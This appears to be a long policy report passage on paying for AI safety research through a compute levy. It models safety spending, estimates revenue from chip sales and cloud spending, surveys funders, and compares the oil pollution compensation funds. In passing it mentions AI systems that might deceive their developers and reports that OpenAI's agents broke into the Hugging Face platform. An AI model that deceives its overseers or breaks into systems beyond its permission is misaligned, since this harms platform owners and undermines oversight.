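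A small levy for safety research would avoid much of this dispute. Albrecht notes that the waste from a tax grows with the square of its rate, so a 1% levy would cause roughly one nine-hundredth of the waste of a 30% tax on the same base. In the insurance example, a 1% levy raises the cost of AI from 10 to 10.1, so the insurer keeps using AI and the government collects 0.1. Albrecht's objection that a compute tax would raise too little is about funding a basic income for the whole population, which costs far more than a research programme.

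Taxing company profits could, in theory, raise money with even less distortion. Korinek and Lockwood note that a chipmaker with little competition may earn more than it needed to make its investment worthwhile. If it would have built a factory for a return of 110 and gets 150, a government could take half of the extra 40 without changing the decision to build. But the extra is hard to identify, because a chip designer may need one big success to pay for several failures. A government that taxed the success as a windfall would discourage the next attempt.

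### Whether danger follows compute

The Diamond–Mirrlees argument against taxing inputs assumes that using an input does no harm to outsiders. When it does, Pigou's case for taxing harm favors taxing the input. Jones believes that AI developers' actions have huge effects on others, which would support some charge.

Albrecht replies that compute may also benefit others. Chipmakers improve with practice, which makes chips cheaper for later buyers, and advances in computing lead to inventions elsewhere that the original company never profits from. If an extra unit of compute caused others $3 of harm and $5 of benefit, the correct policy would be a $2 subsidy. Albrecht doesn't press for one because he distrusts arguments that rest on effects nobody has measured, a caution that also applies to setting a tax by the harm.

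Average harm per unit of compute would be a misleading basis for a levy. Suppose two companies use the same amount of compute, one for a weather model that harms nobody and the other for a system with an expected harm of 20. A levy of 10 on each matches the average, but it charges the first company 10 too much and the second 10 too little.

Models tend to improve predictably as developers add compute, and the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses a systemic risk. But a fixed threshold quickly becomes outdated. Ansari reports that the compute used to train leading models has doubled about every six months, and mentions a proposal to raise the threshold tenfold. At that pace, training compute would also grow tenfold in about 20 months. Distillation, in which developers use a large model to train a smaller one that does much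 of the same work, further weakens the connection between compute and capability.

Expensive compute may weaken the link between how much compute a developer uses and how capable its models are. Bornstein and Bedi argue that American export controls, which made advanced chips scarce in China, pushed the Chinese developer DeepSeek towards methods that matched leading models at a fraction of the cost. Other pressures surely contributed, but a heavy levy could have a similar effect.

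How a developer divides its compute may matter more than the total. Gan models a developer that puts 50% into making its models more capable, 45% into serving customers and 5% into safety research. In one scenario, this split leads to a 75% chance of catastrophe. Moving some compute from serving customers to safety research, with more of it early on, reduces the chance to 51% without changing the total. These percentages come from the scenario's assumptions and aren't forecasts, but a levy on total compute would charge the developer the same amount in both cases.

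A tax could exempt compute used for safety research, but the exemption would be hard to enforce. Gan notes that outsiders have difficulty telling safety research apart from research that makes models more capable, and some work does both. Every developer would have a reason to relabel its projects as safety research, and the tax office would need experts to challenge the labels.

### When expensive compute makes AI less safe

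A levy also affects how much developers themselves spend on safety. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI: Compute Pricing and the Safety Tax* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies this with a model of companies racing to build a powerful system. Each company buys compute and divides it between performance and safety. Better performance relative to its rivals raises its chance of winning, while more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone. The "safety tax" is the extra cost of making a system safe, not a payment to a government.

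The result depends on two equations:

performance = B × (compute spent on performance)^β

safety = A × (compute spent on safety)^α ÷ performance^θ

A and B measure how productive the work is. The exponents α and β describe how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute, and θ describes how much harder a system becomes to keep safe as its performance rises. "Safety" here means the odds against a disaster, so a value of 4 means odds of 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of avoiding one.

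When compute becomes more expensive, companies buy less of it for both safety work and performance. Less safety work makes the system more dangerous, but lower performance makes it easier to make safe. Jensen and colleagues find that the second effect outweighs the first, so that expensive compute improves safety, only if θ is greater than α divided by β.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the odds of avoiding disaster start at 4 to 1, and a high tax makes a company halve both kinds of spending. If θ is 2, the odds improve to about 5.7 to 1, and the chance of avoiding disaster rises from 80% to 85%. If θ is 0.5, the odds worsen to about 3.4 to 1, and the chance falls to 77%.

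Nobody knows which case describes advanced AI. Jensen and colleagues cite one early study in which the helpfulness and harmlessness of language models improved at similar rates as the models grew, but this is weak evidence about systems that might deceive their developers. They reached their own result by solving a mathematical model on a computer for many combinations of values, and they don't claim to have proved it in general.

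Their model also leaves out what a government does with the money. If a levy paid for research that every developer could use, it would raise A. In the unfavourable case, where θ is 0.5, a 1% levy that made companies buy 1% less compute would lower the odds against disaster by about 0.25%. The research would only have to make safety work 0.25% more productive to offset that. This assumes that companies don't respond by cutting their own safety spending, which some might.

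If only the United States imposed a levy while American companies were ahead, the levy would also help their foreign competitors catch up. In the model, close competition usually encourages companies to cut corners, and where θ is high, helping the leader is safer than helping its rivals. At a rate of 1% this effect would probably be small, but it is another reason to prefer a levy that several countries impose together.

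Jensen, in *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing the price of compute isn't an especially promising way to improve safety. He thinks conditional pricing would probably be much better, such as a discount for companies that pass a safety audit. A levy could include a refund for companies that pass, but it would then raise less money as more of them did, reducing the income of any fund that depended on it.

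### What a one per cent levy would raise

NVIDIA (2026) reported data-centre revenue of $89.0 billion for the quarter to 26 July 2026. At that pace, annual revenue would be $356 billion, and a 1% levy on it would raise about $3.6 billion.

A broader tax base is the capital spending of the largest cloud companies. Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, and 1% of that is $7.25 billion. In July, Fortune and SiliconANGLE reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet had raised its plan to $195–205 billion, so the total is probably higher now.

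These two sums overlap, because the four companies are among Nvidia's largest customers. Suppose one of them spends $1 billion on a data centre, including $500 million for Nvidia chips. A 1% levy on capital spending would raise $10 million, and a 1% levy on the chips would raise $5 million. A government that imposed both would collect $15 million, but it would be taxing the chips twice. Adding $3.6 billion to $7.25 billion likewise counts the four companies' purchases of Nvidia chips twice.

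Nvidia's sales include chips bought by many companies besides these four, while the four companies' capital spending also covers buildings, power equipment and chips from other makers. Both figures are worldwide, so a levy in one country would apply to only part of either.

If companies can deduct the levy from their taxable profits, as they can most business costs, they will pay less income tax, and the government will gain less than the levy collects. At the US federal rate of 21%, a levy that collected $3.6 billion would leave the government about $2.8 billion better off.

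The income would also be unsteady. Nvidia's data-centre revenue had grown 117% in a year, so the same levy would have raised only about $1.6 billion at the previous year's pace of sales. Sales could fall as sharply if investment in AI slowed. A fund that employed researchers on long contracts would need to save money in good years or have the government guarantee a minimum income.

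## Who pays for AI safety research and what a shared fund would buy

A 1% levy on Nvidia's data-centre sales would raise about $3.6 billion a year, several times what any government or charity openly spends on AI safety. Most of the disclosed funding today comes from a few charities. AI developers also do a great deal of safety research, but outsiders don't know how much they spend on it.

### Government institutes

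Britain's AI Security Institute tests new models and funds outside research. The UK science ministry, DSIT (2025), allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that through 2029/30. In October 2026, the Chancellor promised another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), but the announcement gives no period. If the extra money were spread evenly over the three years from April 2027, the institute's budget would be £100 million a year.

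Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), received $10 million in fiscal 2026. The money came out of $55 million for AI research at its parent agency, the standards institute NIST, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), an appeal to the congressional committees that set the budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reported that the centre had received the same amount in each of the previous two years.

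*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) reports that the Trump administration asked Congress for $28 million for the centre for fiscal 2027. A House bill would provide $20 million a year, though its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre needs closer to $100 million. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) still put the budget at $10 million, about one-eighth of the British figure. By then the centre had been renamed to include "Super Intelligence" and had no permanent director.

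The nearest thing to a shared international fund is the Alignment Project, which the British institute launched in 2025 to support research into making AI systems reliably do what people intend. Its first round awarded more than £27 million to about 60 projects in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia, charities, and companies including OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Anthropic all contributed voluntarily.

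The government promised a second round for the summer of 2026. According to a later notice on the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* page, a similar programme is unlikely that year, though the institute still expects to offer other academic grants. The notice gives no reason. Researchers who had planned to apply that summer had to find the money elsewhere.

### Charities and companies

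The largest charitable funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone it committed $352 million, about as much as in all of 2025.

These totals depend heavily on what counts as safety work. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* counted only about $12 million of the same funder's 2024 grants as technical work on alignment and oversight, or 7% of the $168 million. The rest may be just as useful, but the two figures give very different estimates of how much money goes into making AI systems controllable.

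Several smaller funders are growing too. The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, puts Longview Philanthropy's 2025 total at over $60 million and reports that Macroscopic Ventures plans to give $100 million in 2026. Its author doesn't know how much funders give in private grants. Adding up the public grants could also count some money twice, because a charity that gave to the Alignment Project may include that gift in its own total.

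The developers' charitable arms could eventually dwarf all of this funding. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation holds a 26% stake in the company, worth about $130 billion, but gave away only about $7.6 million in 2024, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation's $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Zaremba announced in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalising more than $130 million in grants in 2026 for what it calls AI resilience. But the safety of AI models is one of four areas in that programme, alongside biosecurity, cybersecurity and the effects of AI on young people, and the foundation had not yet published how much each would receive.

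Anthropic plans to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, which would be worth $100 billion if the company were valued at $2 trillion. The fund is mainly for giving other than safety research. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that the company's safety research will continue in-house but gives no figure for its cost.

That cost is the biggest gap in the accounts. Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, writes that AI companies invest "substantial resources" in model safety but gives no number. For a developer that spends $20 billion a year on compute, guessing that 5% goes to safety research when the true share is 3% would be an error of $400 million, about five times the British institute's annual budget. Without the real number, a government couldn't tell whether its levy had added to the developer's safety research or replaced some of it.

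The developers' joint effort is much smaller. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and paid into its AI Safety Fund along with several charities. The fund has a little over $10 million and has made two rounds of grants, according to the forum's *AI Safety Fund* page.

### What an international body would cost

In *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, Curl (2024) reviewed the budgets of 20 international bodies to estimate what a new one for AI would cost. The cost depends mostly on what the organization is set up to do.

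| Job | Estimated cost per year | Existing comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Building scientific consensus | $5–50 million | The UN's climate science panel |
| Political coordination | $50–500 million | The network of national AI safety institutes |
| Enforcing standards | $50–500 million | The International Atomic Energy Agency |
| Handling systemic risks and crises | $100 million–1 billion | The World Health Organization's emergency work |
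| Joint research | $1–10 billion | CERN, the European physics laboratory |
| Sharing the benefits of AI | $1–10 billion | Gavi and the Global Fund, which pay for vaccines and medicines |

The top of each range is about ten times the bottom, so these are only order-of-magnitude estimates. The 1% levy would raise $3.6 billion, which is within the range for joint research and many times the cost of a climate-style science panel.

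Curl's budget figures, from 2024, were £100 million for the British institute and $10 million for the American one. The British institute now has £60 million a year before the Chancellor's extra money, and the American institute's budget has barely changed. Private spending has changed much more. Curl already doubted that an international laboratory could match companies planning to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres, and the four largest cloud companies now plan to spend about $725 billion in 2026 alone. The top of his range for joint research is 1.4% of that amount.

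But a safety programme doesn't have to match them. Curl points out that research on risks often needs only enough compute to test and adjust existing models, which is far cheaper than training new ones. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory, was doing leading research with about $30 million of compute a year. Even if that bill has tripled since 2024, $1 billion would pay for the compute of 11 such laboratories.

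An international body can raise money through assessed contributions, which members owe under an agreed scale. Curl wants the scale to be based on how much each member benefits from the body. The International Maritime Organization charges by the tonnage of a state's merchant fleet and the World Trade Organization by its share of trade, so the states that use these bodies most also pay most.

For AI safety, the obvious scale for contributions is each state's share of the world's AI compute. This would break Curl's rule, because a country with no data centres gains as much from the research as any other. Charging by compute would instead reflect each state's part in creating the risk, which is arguably fairer. But the states with the most chips could refuse, as in the earlier five-state example, and they can most easily run their own programmes.

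Members also need a reason to keep paying. The United Nations suspended Lebanon's vote in 2023 over unpaid dues, and Curl suggests that an AI body could withhold compute or model evaluations from members that don't pay. The body would also need to be lenient with members in financial trouble. CERN let Greece suspend its payments during the debt crisis of 2011, when Greece would otherwise have had to cut off research at home.

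Voluntary contributions are easier to obtain than compulsory dues but riskier to rely on. They made up more than 75% of the World Health Organization's budget, and some observers thought the organization delayed declaring the coronavirus an emergency for fear of losing China's contributions. An AI body would regularly have to publish findings that upset the American or Chinese government. Curl therefore argues that the body should be able to do its core work even if every voluntary contribution stopped. But compulsory dues bind only members, and members can leave, as Trump ordered the United States to do with the World Health Organization in January 2025.

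Fees could cover a little of the cost. If about 45 companies each paid $200,000 a year for a compulsory audit, the body would collect about $9 million a year, which might pay for a science panel but not for a research programme.

### Australia's farm levies as a model

The Australian Academy of Science, in *Data centres alone won't make Australia an AI nation*, proposes a 2.5% levy on the revenue of AI providers, large cloud companies and data-centre operators. The proposal is modelled on the levies that Australian farmers pay for research. Farmers pay a small compulsory charge on what they sell, and a research body for their industry, often a statutory corporation, spends the money. The government also contributes, generally up to 0.5% of the value of the industry's output. If grain growers sold A$10 billion of grain and paid 1%, they would raise A$100 million and the government could add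 up to A$50 million.

A levy on growers solves the free-rider problem for research such as breeding drought-resistant wheat, which every grower could plant. Growers want the research, so the levy is fairly easy to defend. AI developers would have less reason to want a safety levy, because much of the benefit would go to the public.

The Academy's stated purposes are closer to the farm model. Its levy would pay for national computing infrastructure and AI research, so that Australia does more than host other countries' data centres. The Academy treats safety separately, as a matter for regulation. It says companies that train high-risk AI agents in Australia, or on Australian infrastructure, should have to prove that the systems are safe and report serious problems. Each company would then pay to prove its own system safe, and the levy would not have to fund any safety research.

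The Academy had earlier proposed spending A$200 million a year on high-performance computing. A 2.5% levy would raise that from A$8 billion of revenue. But a levy on revenue can tax the same sale several times. Suppose a customer pays an AI provider $100, the provider pays a cloud company $60, and the cloud company pays a data-centre operator $30. Their combined revenue is $190, so they would owe $4.75 in total, unless the law let each company deduct what it paid to the next. A company that owned all three businesses would owe only $2.50, which would favour the largest firms.

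### A fund for access, and tax credits

The UN secretary-general's advisory body on AI proposed a global AI fund in 2024, but for a different purpose. *UN wants global AI fund to help developing nations adapt to tech* (2024) reported that governments and companies would pay for models, computing power and training programmes in developing countries. Wendy Hall, a member of the advisory body, compared the need for the fund to climate change, where in her view rich countries had left poorer ones unable to respond.

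In Curl's terms this is benefit sharing, and it could easily use several billion dollars a year. A levy that paid for both access and safety research would therefore need a fixed share for each, or the larger claim could crowd out the smaller. Combining the two could still help, because countries without an AI industry may care more about access to the technology than about safety research, and an offer of computing power would give them a reason to join an agreement on both.

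In *Tax Levers for a Safer AI Future*, Eyal and Arbel would leave most of the spending to companies. They propose tax credits for safety research and for customers who buy safe AI products, along with rising tax penalties for companies that break the rules. The penalty money would fund public safety research.

A credit for safety research is useful only if it leads companies to do more of it. If the rate is 20% and a company spends $100 million on safety research, the government gives up $20 million. That buys $20 million of extra research if the company would otherwise have spent $80 million, but none if it would have spent $100 million anyway. A government could restrict the credit to spending above last year's level, but AI companies are growing so fast that most would qualify without changing their plans.

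The credit would tempt companies to relabel other work as safety work, as would a tax exemption for safety compute. A summary on Arbel's website (2025) suggests that the US tax office could demand detailed documentation and compare it with industry benchmarks, drawing on its experience with existing research credits. Even honestly claimed work might do little for anyone else, because a company could take the credit without publishing its results unless the law required publication. The penalties would raise less as more companies complied, so they would be a poor source of steady income for public research.

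### Whether money is the bottleneck

A larger budget helps only if there are people to hire and projects to fund. The Alignment Project's first grants averaged about £450,000, or roughly $600,000. A fund that spent $3.6 billion a year on grants of that size would have to find 6,000 projects annually, a hundred times as many as the first round supported. The field probably could not supply that many good projects soon.

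The charities' recent growth is mixed evidence on whether the field can absorb more money. Coefficient Giving committed $352 million in a single month, so the field can evidently absorb more than it used to. But Coefficient Giving also launched a programme, Project Tailwind, to encourage more ambitious new safety projects, which suggests that good proposals were scarcer than money.

Government is short of AI safety experts partly because it lacks the money to hire them. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told Congress that CAISI struggles to recruit because the experts it needs can earn more in the private sector. If one such expert cost $500,000 a year in pay and overheads, the centre's whole budget would pay for 20. A levy could fix this staff shortage much more easily than it could produce 6,000 research projects.

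Access to the models is a separate problem, because outside evaluators see only what developers choose to show them. The Associated Press noted that developers can also do without an evaluator altogether. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that the American centre lacks not only money but also authority and influence, because no one in the federal government or at the leading companies is legally required to listen to it.

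The British institute also lacks regulatory powers, yet it seems to achieve more. Transformer reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for several 2026 models list vulnerabilities that the British institute found but none from CAISI. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, so money probably helps even without legal powers. Its closer ties to the rest of government may explain part of the difference, and CAISI may have found flaws that the companies didn't list.

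However, more money wouldn't give testers access to a company's models if the company refused. A legislature that can make developers pay a levy can also make them open their models to inspection. This requirement would cost the public little, and without it much of the levy could go on research into models that researchers can't examine properly.

### Whether the research would serve the payers

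Safety research sometimes has to embarrass the companies that pay for it by showing that a product is dangerous or a safeguard doesn't work, whereas farm research is supposed to serve the farmers who pay for it.

The industry's own AI Safety Fund offers little protection against this conflict. It pays for independent research on AI companies' products, but the companies' trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, now manages it. An outside organisation, the Meridian Institute, originally ran the fund. Meridian announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Forum took over, according to the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. Researchers who want another grant have an obvious reason to be careful about criticising the companies, though this doesn't prove that the Forum has chosen the wrong projects.

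The Alignment Project keeps its funders further from the choice of projects. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about 21% of the total, and says that the money doesn't influence which projects the British institute selects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. Curl recommends formal rules for such gifts, including a minimum number of donors and a cap on any one donor's share. If the other donors had given the same amounts, a 15% cap would have limited OpenAI to about £3.8 million, so the project would have given up £1.8 million for the extra independence.

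Gifts of computing power raise the same problem. Britain is putting £100 million into a new laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and OpenAI and Anthropic will give it up to £200 million in credits for their models. The laboratory may well need those models, but it will depend on two companies for a resource worth up to twice the government's contribution.

Charitable money can also depend on the industry's success. Redwood Research, one of the groups OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, has a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Stan (2026) concludes in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly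 depends on their valuations.

A compute levy would keep part of that dependence, because its revenue would also rise and fall with the industry. But a company that disliked a finding couldn't withhold its payment. It would have to lobby the government to cut the levy or change how the fund spends the money, which is slower and more public.

Governments can also interfere with safety work. In June 2026 the Trump administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of AI models, according to Transformer. Congress, rather than the developers, funded the centre, and a guaranteed income from a levy would not have given it the right to publish.

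## The oil pollution funds and their charge per tonne

Public budgets and donations pay for the AI safety research that outsiders can see. For tanker spills, governments instead set up a compulsory international charge. The International Oil Pollution Compensation Funds (IOPC Funds), a small organisation in London, directly bill the companies that receive oil by sea. The money compensates people whose coasts, boats or businesses suffer from a spill.

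After the tanker Torrey Canyon was wrecked off Cornwall in 1967, governments agreed to split the cost of spills between shipowners and the companies that receive the oil. The shipowner's insurer pays first, up to a limit that rises with the size of the ship. The 1992 Fund, named after the treaty that created it in its present form, covers further losses up to a second limit. According to IOPC Funds' *2025 Annual Report* (2026), it has 123 member states, 34 of which also belong to a Supplementary Fund for the largest spills, which has never had to pay a claim.

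### From a tonne of oil to an invoice

Every year, each member state reports who received more than 150,000 tonnes of crude or heavy fuel oil by sea, and how much each received. The Assembly, where each state has one vote, then decides how much money the Fund needs. The secretariat divides that sum by the total tonnage to get a rate per tonne, and invoices each receiver for payment by 1 March. The state owes nothing unless it has volunteered to pay for its companies (IOPC Funds, 2025).

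The treaty requires member states to enforce these bills under their own law, and the Fund's director can sue a company that doesn't pay. A few governments also help collect the money. South Africa's tax service, SARS, does so under a policy set out in its *International Oil Pollution Compensation Fund* (2026).

Oil counts each time a port or terminal receives it from a ship, wherever it came from. A cargo that stops in one member's port and sails on to another therefore counts twice. Oil that lands in a non-member state and continues overland to a member also counts, so a refinery can't avoid the charge by importing through a neighbour.

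The Fund's general account pays for administration and for roughly the first £4.1 million of each spill. A more expensive spill gets its own account, and companies contribute to that account according to how much oil they received in the year before the spill. A company can't reduce its share by importing less afterwards, and a country that joins later doesn't pay for earlier spills.

The table shows the invoice due on 1 March 2026 for a company that received 10 million tonnes in each of the relevant years.

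| Account | Year of oil counted | Pence per tonne | Amount owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| General account | 2024 | 0.554 | £55,355 |
| Bow Jubail spill, Rotterdam, 2018 | 2017 | 0.420 | £42,006 |
| Princess Empress spill, Philippines, 2023 | 2022 | 0.346 | £34,586 |
| Marine Honour spill, Singapore, 2024 | 2023 | 1.041 | £104,126 |
| Total | | 2.361 | £236,073 |

If the oil cost £400 a tonne, the charge would add about 0.006% to its price. A company has little reason to reroute a tanker to save that.

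The bill varies with the number and size of spills. Companies owed a total of £63 million in March 2025 and £34.5 million a year later. The most the Fund has collected for a single spill in one year was £75 million, or 5.5 pence a tonne, in 2004 for the Prestige, a tanker that sank off Spain. If a spill costs less than expected, the Fund returns the surplus. It collected £118 million for the Erika, which sank off France in 1999, and later returned £51.2 million.

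Because the Assembly sets the total before the rate, a fall in oil imports raises the rate and leaves the Fund's income unchanged. A safety fund that used the same method would have a steadier income than one that relied on a fixed 1% levy on chip sales. If it needed $500 million and chip sales halved, the rate would double and researchers would keep their contracts.

The system is also cheap to run. The secretariat has 26 staff and a director, and in 2025 it invoiced 261 contributors for a total of more than £62 million. Administration cost about £5.5 million that year, and victims received £34.2 million.

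### What the Funds have paid

The Funds have paid £823 million in compensation since 1978, for more than 150 incidents. Most of the recent claims are small. After the Princess Empress, a tanker of 508 gross tons, sank in the Philippines, the joint claims office registered 40,842 claims, mainly from the fishing industry. By the end of 2025, almost 37,000 of them had resulted in a payment.

The Fund can compensate victims even when nobody knows who was responsible for a spill. The barge Gulfstream, which had no insurer, spilled an estimated 4,652 tonnes of fuel oil off Tobago in 2024. Investigators still haven't established who owned the barge, but the Fund has paid about £4.9 million in compensation. A similar fund could help compensate victims of harm from AI, which can be equally hard to trace to its source.

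For each spill, the shipowner and the 1992 Fund together pay at most 203 million special drawing rights, the International Monetary Fund's unit of account, or about £208 million at the December 2025 exchange rate. Liability Risk and Insurance's *Oil pollution compensation limits of liability increased* gives the same limit as about £165 million, using an earlier exchange rate. If valid claims came to £300 million, each victim would get about 69% of their claim. Membership of the Supplementary Fund raises the limit to about $1 billion.

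### Who pays for whom

Companies in five countries received half of the oil that members reported for 2024: India (17.3%), Japan (9.9%), South Korea (9.8%), Italy (6.9%) and the Netherlands (6.3%), according to IOPC Funds' *Contributing Oil Received in the Calendar Year 2024* (2026). Companies in 38 other member states received none, so they owed nothing to the general account for that year, though those states' coasts had the same cover.

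Trinidad and Tobago, where the Gulfstream sank, is one of those 38. The Philippines received 0.5% of the oil. If its share was similar in 2022, Philippine companies owe about £130,000 of the £25 million that the Fund has levied for the Princess Empress. The arrangement works much like insurance with premiums based on trade instead of risk.

Small importers pay a little more under the Supplementary Fund, which charges every member as if it had received at least a million tonnes of oil, with the government paying for any shortfall. The fund also had to make a concession to Japan, its largest member, which received 31.6% of the members' oil when the fund first collected money in 2006. A transitional rule capped Japan's share of the cost at 20%, so Japanese companies paid 0.11 pence a tonne and everyone else paid 0.20 pence. The cap ended once the fund had grown. A compute levy might need a similar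 cap to attract the United States, whose share of the world's AI chips is even larger.

The United States is only an observer at the 1992 Fund, and China's membership covers only Hong Kong. The Fund can operate without the world's two largest oil importers because it pays only for damage in member states. A country that stays out spares its companies the charge but gets no compensation from the Fund for spills. Safety research lacks this protection against free riding because countries that don't help fund it can still benefit from it.

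### Missing reports, unpaid bills and uninsured ships

The Fund can't invoice a company it doesn't know about. At the end of 2025, reports were missing from 29 member states and from Sint Maarten, a self-governing part of the Kingdom of the Netherlands. The Dominican Republic had filed nothing for any year since 1999, according to IOPC Funds' *Unreported Contributing Oil* (2026).

Companies had paid 99.58% of all the contributions that the 1992 Fund had levied up to November 2025. That figure excludes bills the Fund never sent because a state filed no report. The missing amount is probably small for recent years, since the Fund's estimates of unreported oil added only about 20 million tonnes, or 1.4%, to the 2024 total.

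The Fund has three ways to put pressure on members:

- It can withhold compensation from a government that is at least two years behind with its reports or has a company at least two years behind with its payments. Fishermen and other private victims still get their money.
- It can estimate a country's oil and send invoices on that basis. It prepared estimates for six countries and issued the first of these invoices in March 2025.
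- It can keep a state off the 15-member committee that rules on claims.

Sixteen states were subject to the first measure at the end of 2025. One was Russia, where a company was behind with its payments and two tankers had caused spills in 2024, so the government would have to wait for any compensation of its own. The measure puts less pressure on a country that has never had a spill. Withholding money may be more effective in an AI scheme that makes regular payments, because a state would lose money every year.

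Uninsured ships are a growing problem. On 8 June 2026 an explosion disabled the tanker Caroline Bezengi, which was carrying roughly 800,000 barrels of Russian crude to India. It later ran onto rocks off Oman, and the oil reached the mainland, according to FleetLeaks' *Shadow Fleet's Dark Legacy* (2026). The European Union, Britain and the United States had sanctioned the ship, and The Maritime Executive's *Wrecked Tanker Continues Uncontrolled Oil Discharge off Oman* suggests it was under-insured.

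Oman belongs to the 1992 Fund, so companies in other member states could have to pay for this spill. If the spill cost the Fund £150 million, the company in the invoice example would owe about £1 million. But the treaty excludes damage from acts of war, and some security sources suspect that a mine caused the explosion. Unless investigators can establish the cause, the claims could be in dispute for years.

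### The American tax per barrel

The United States helped negotiate a revised version of the treaty in 1984 but never joined. Opponents in Congress objected that it would limit what a polluter owed and override state laws that set no limit. After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The act let states keep their own liability laws and financed a national Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund with a tax on oil.

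The tax was most recently 9 cents a barrel. Refineries owed it on the crude they received, including crude from American wells, and importers owed it on petroleum products. The tax on 10 million tonnes, or about 73 million barrels, came to $6.6 million, roughly 20 times the invoice in the table. The American fund keeps a large reserve and pays for some federal work on preventing spills, whereas the 1992 Fund raises most of its money after a spill.

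Although the tax has the higher rate, its income is less secure because it has an expiry date. Congress let it lapse at the end of 1994, and collection didn't resume until 2006. The Internal Revenue Service clarified on 7 January 2026 that the tax had expired again (McLoone, 2026, *Tax Funding Oil Spill Cleanups Has Expired, IRS Clarifies*). During a lapse, the fund can use its reserve and recover costs from polluters, but a research programme with little in reserve could lose its staff. The treaty charge has no expiry date, so its income doesn't depend on any one legislature renewing it.

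### Getting enough countries to start

Governments modelled a treaty for chemicals and other hazardous cargo on the oil treaty, with receivers also paying into a fund. They adopted it in 1996 and revised it in 2010, but it will not take effect until 29 November 2027, according to MarineLink's *IMO treaty on Hazardous and Noxious Cargo to Enter into Force* (2026).

Part of the delay comes from the cost of joining early. A £40 million payout costs £2 a tonne when shared over 20 million tonnes of cargo, but 10 pence a tonne over 400 million. The treaty therefore needed at least 12 states and 40 million tonnes of cargo a year before it could start. Eight states with about 22 million tonnes had joined by February 2026. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden then ratified in the same month, as they had long planned, so that none of them would bear too much of the cost. A compute levy could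 use a similar threshold, set high enough to include most of the world's AI chips.

### The same design for AI chips

Under an AI version of the oil system, states would report which companies received more than a set quantity of advanced chips. An assembly would set the budget, and the fund would invoice each company. Suppose the fund needed $500 million and companies in member states received 10 million chips of equal power. The rate would be $50 a chip, and a company that received 200,000 chips would owe $10 million. If countries with a tenth of the chips filed no reports, the rate for everyone else would rise to about $56.

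Missing reports should be easier to detect for chips than for oil. Nvidia and a few other sellers account for most of the supply, and customs offices record shipments across borders. The fund could compare the sellers' records with what each state reports and send estimated invoices where the two don't match.

But several of the oil rules would need changing:

- A refinery uses up its oil and has to buy more, while a chip works for years. The fund could charge for each chip once on arrival or bill its owner every year, which would mean keeping track of resales.
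- Tonnes of crude are similar enough to count equally. Chips differ greatly in power, so the rate would have to follow performance.
- Oil counts at every port it passes through. Chips often cross several borders before anyone installs them, so the charge should apply only at the final data centre.

AI chips are also easier to smuggle than oil, since a server with eight of them fits in a van and 150,000 tonnes of oil would be impossible to hide. A levy of $50 a chip would give people little reason to smuggle. But people already smuggle chips, mainly to get around export bans, and those chips would escape the levy too.

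Rented computing power is harder to charge for. A company that rents chips does not take delivery of them, so the data centre's owner would get the invoice and could pass on the cost. If the data centre were in a country outside the scheme, nobody would owe anything. The oil treaty closes a similar gap by counting oil that arrives overland from a non-member. To close it for computing, members would have to charge their own companies for time rented abroad. That would require customer records like those the American rule on remote access already encourages, or reliable meters in the chips.

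The absence of the largest countries would also matter more for a compute levy than it does for the oil funds. A dangerous AI system trained in Texas could harm people in every member state, whether or not the United States paid the levy.

### Compensation after the event

After an accident, the 1992 Fund pays for damage, cleanup and measures to contain the spill. It doesn't pay for safer ships, and its charge doesn't encourage them, because receivers pay the same amount per tonne whether the oil arrives in a new tanker or a rusting one. Governments regulate ship safety separately, through rules on design and inspection.

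Compensation is also easier to budget for than research or restraint. A fisherman can show what he used to earn, and experts can check his claim against the local catch. The Assembly then has a fairly clear sum to collect. An assembly for AI safety would have no such claims to add up, so its members would have to negotiate the research and restraint budgets each year.

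## The shipping emissions charge at the International Maritime Organization

The oil funds collect money for spills that have already happened. In April 2025 governments approved a much larger international charge, this one on greenhouse gas emissions from ships. It would raise more than $10 billion a year and give shipowners a reason to pollute less, but governments have not yet adopted it. The United States opposes the charge in principle, and in December 2026 governments agreed to continue negotiating from a weaker text.

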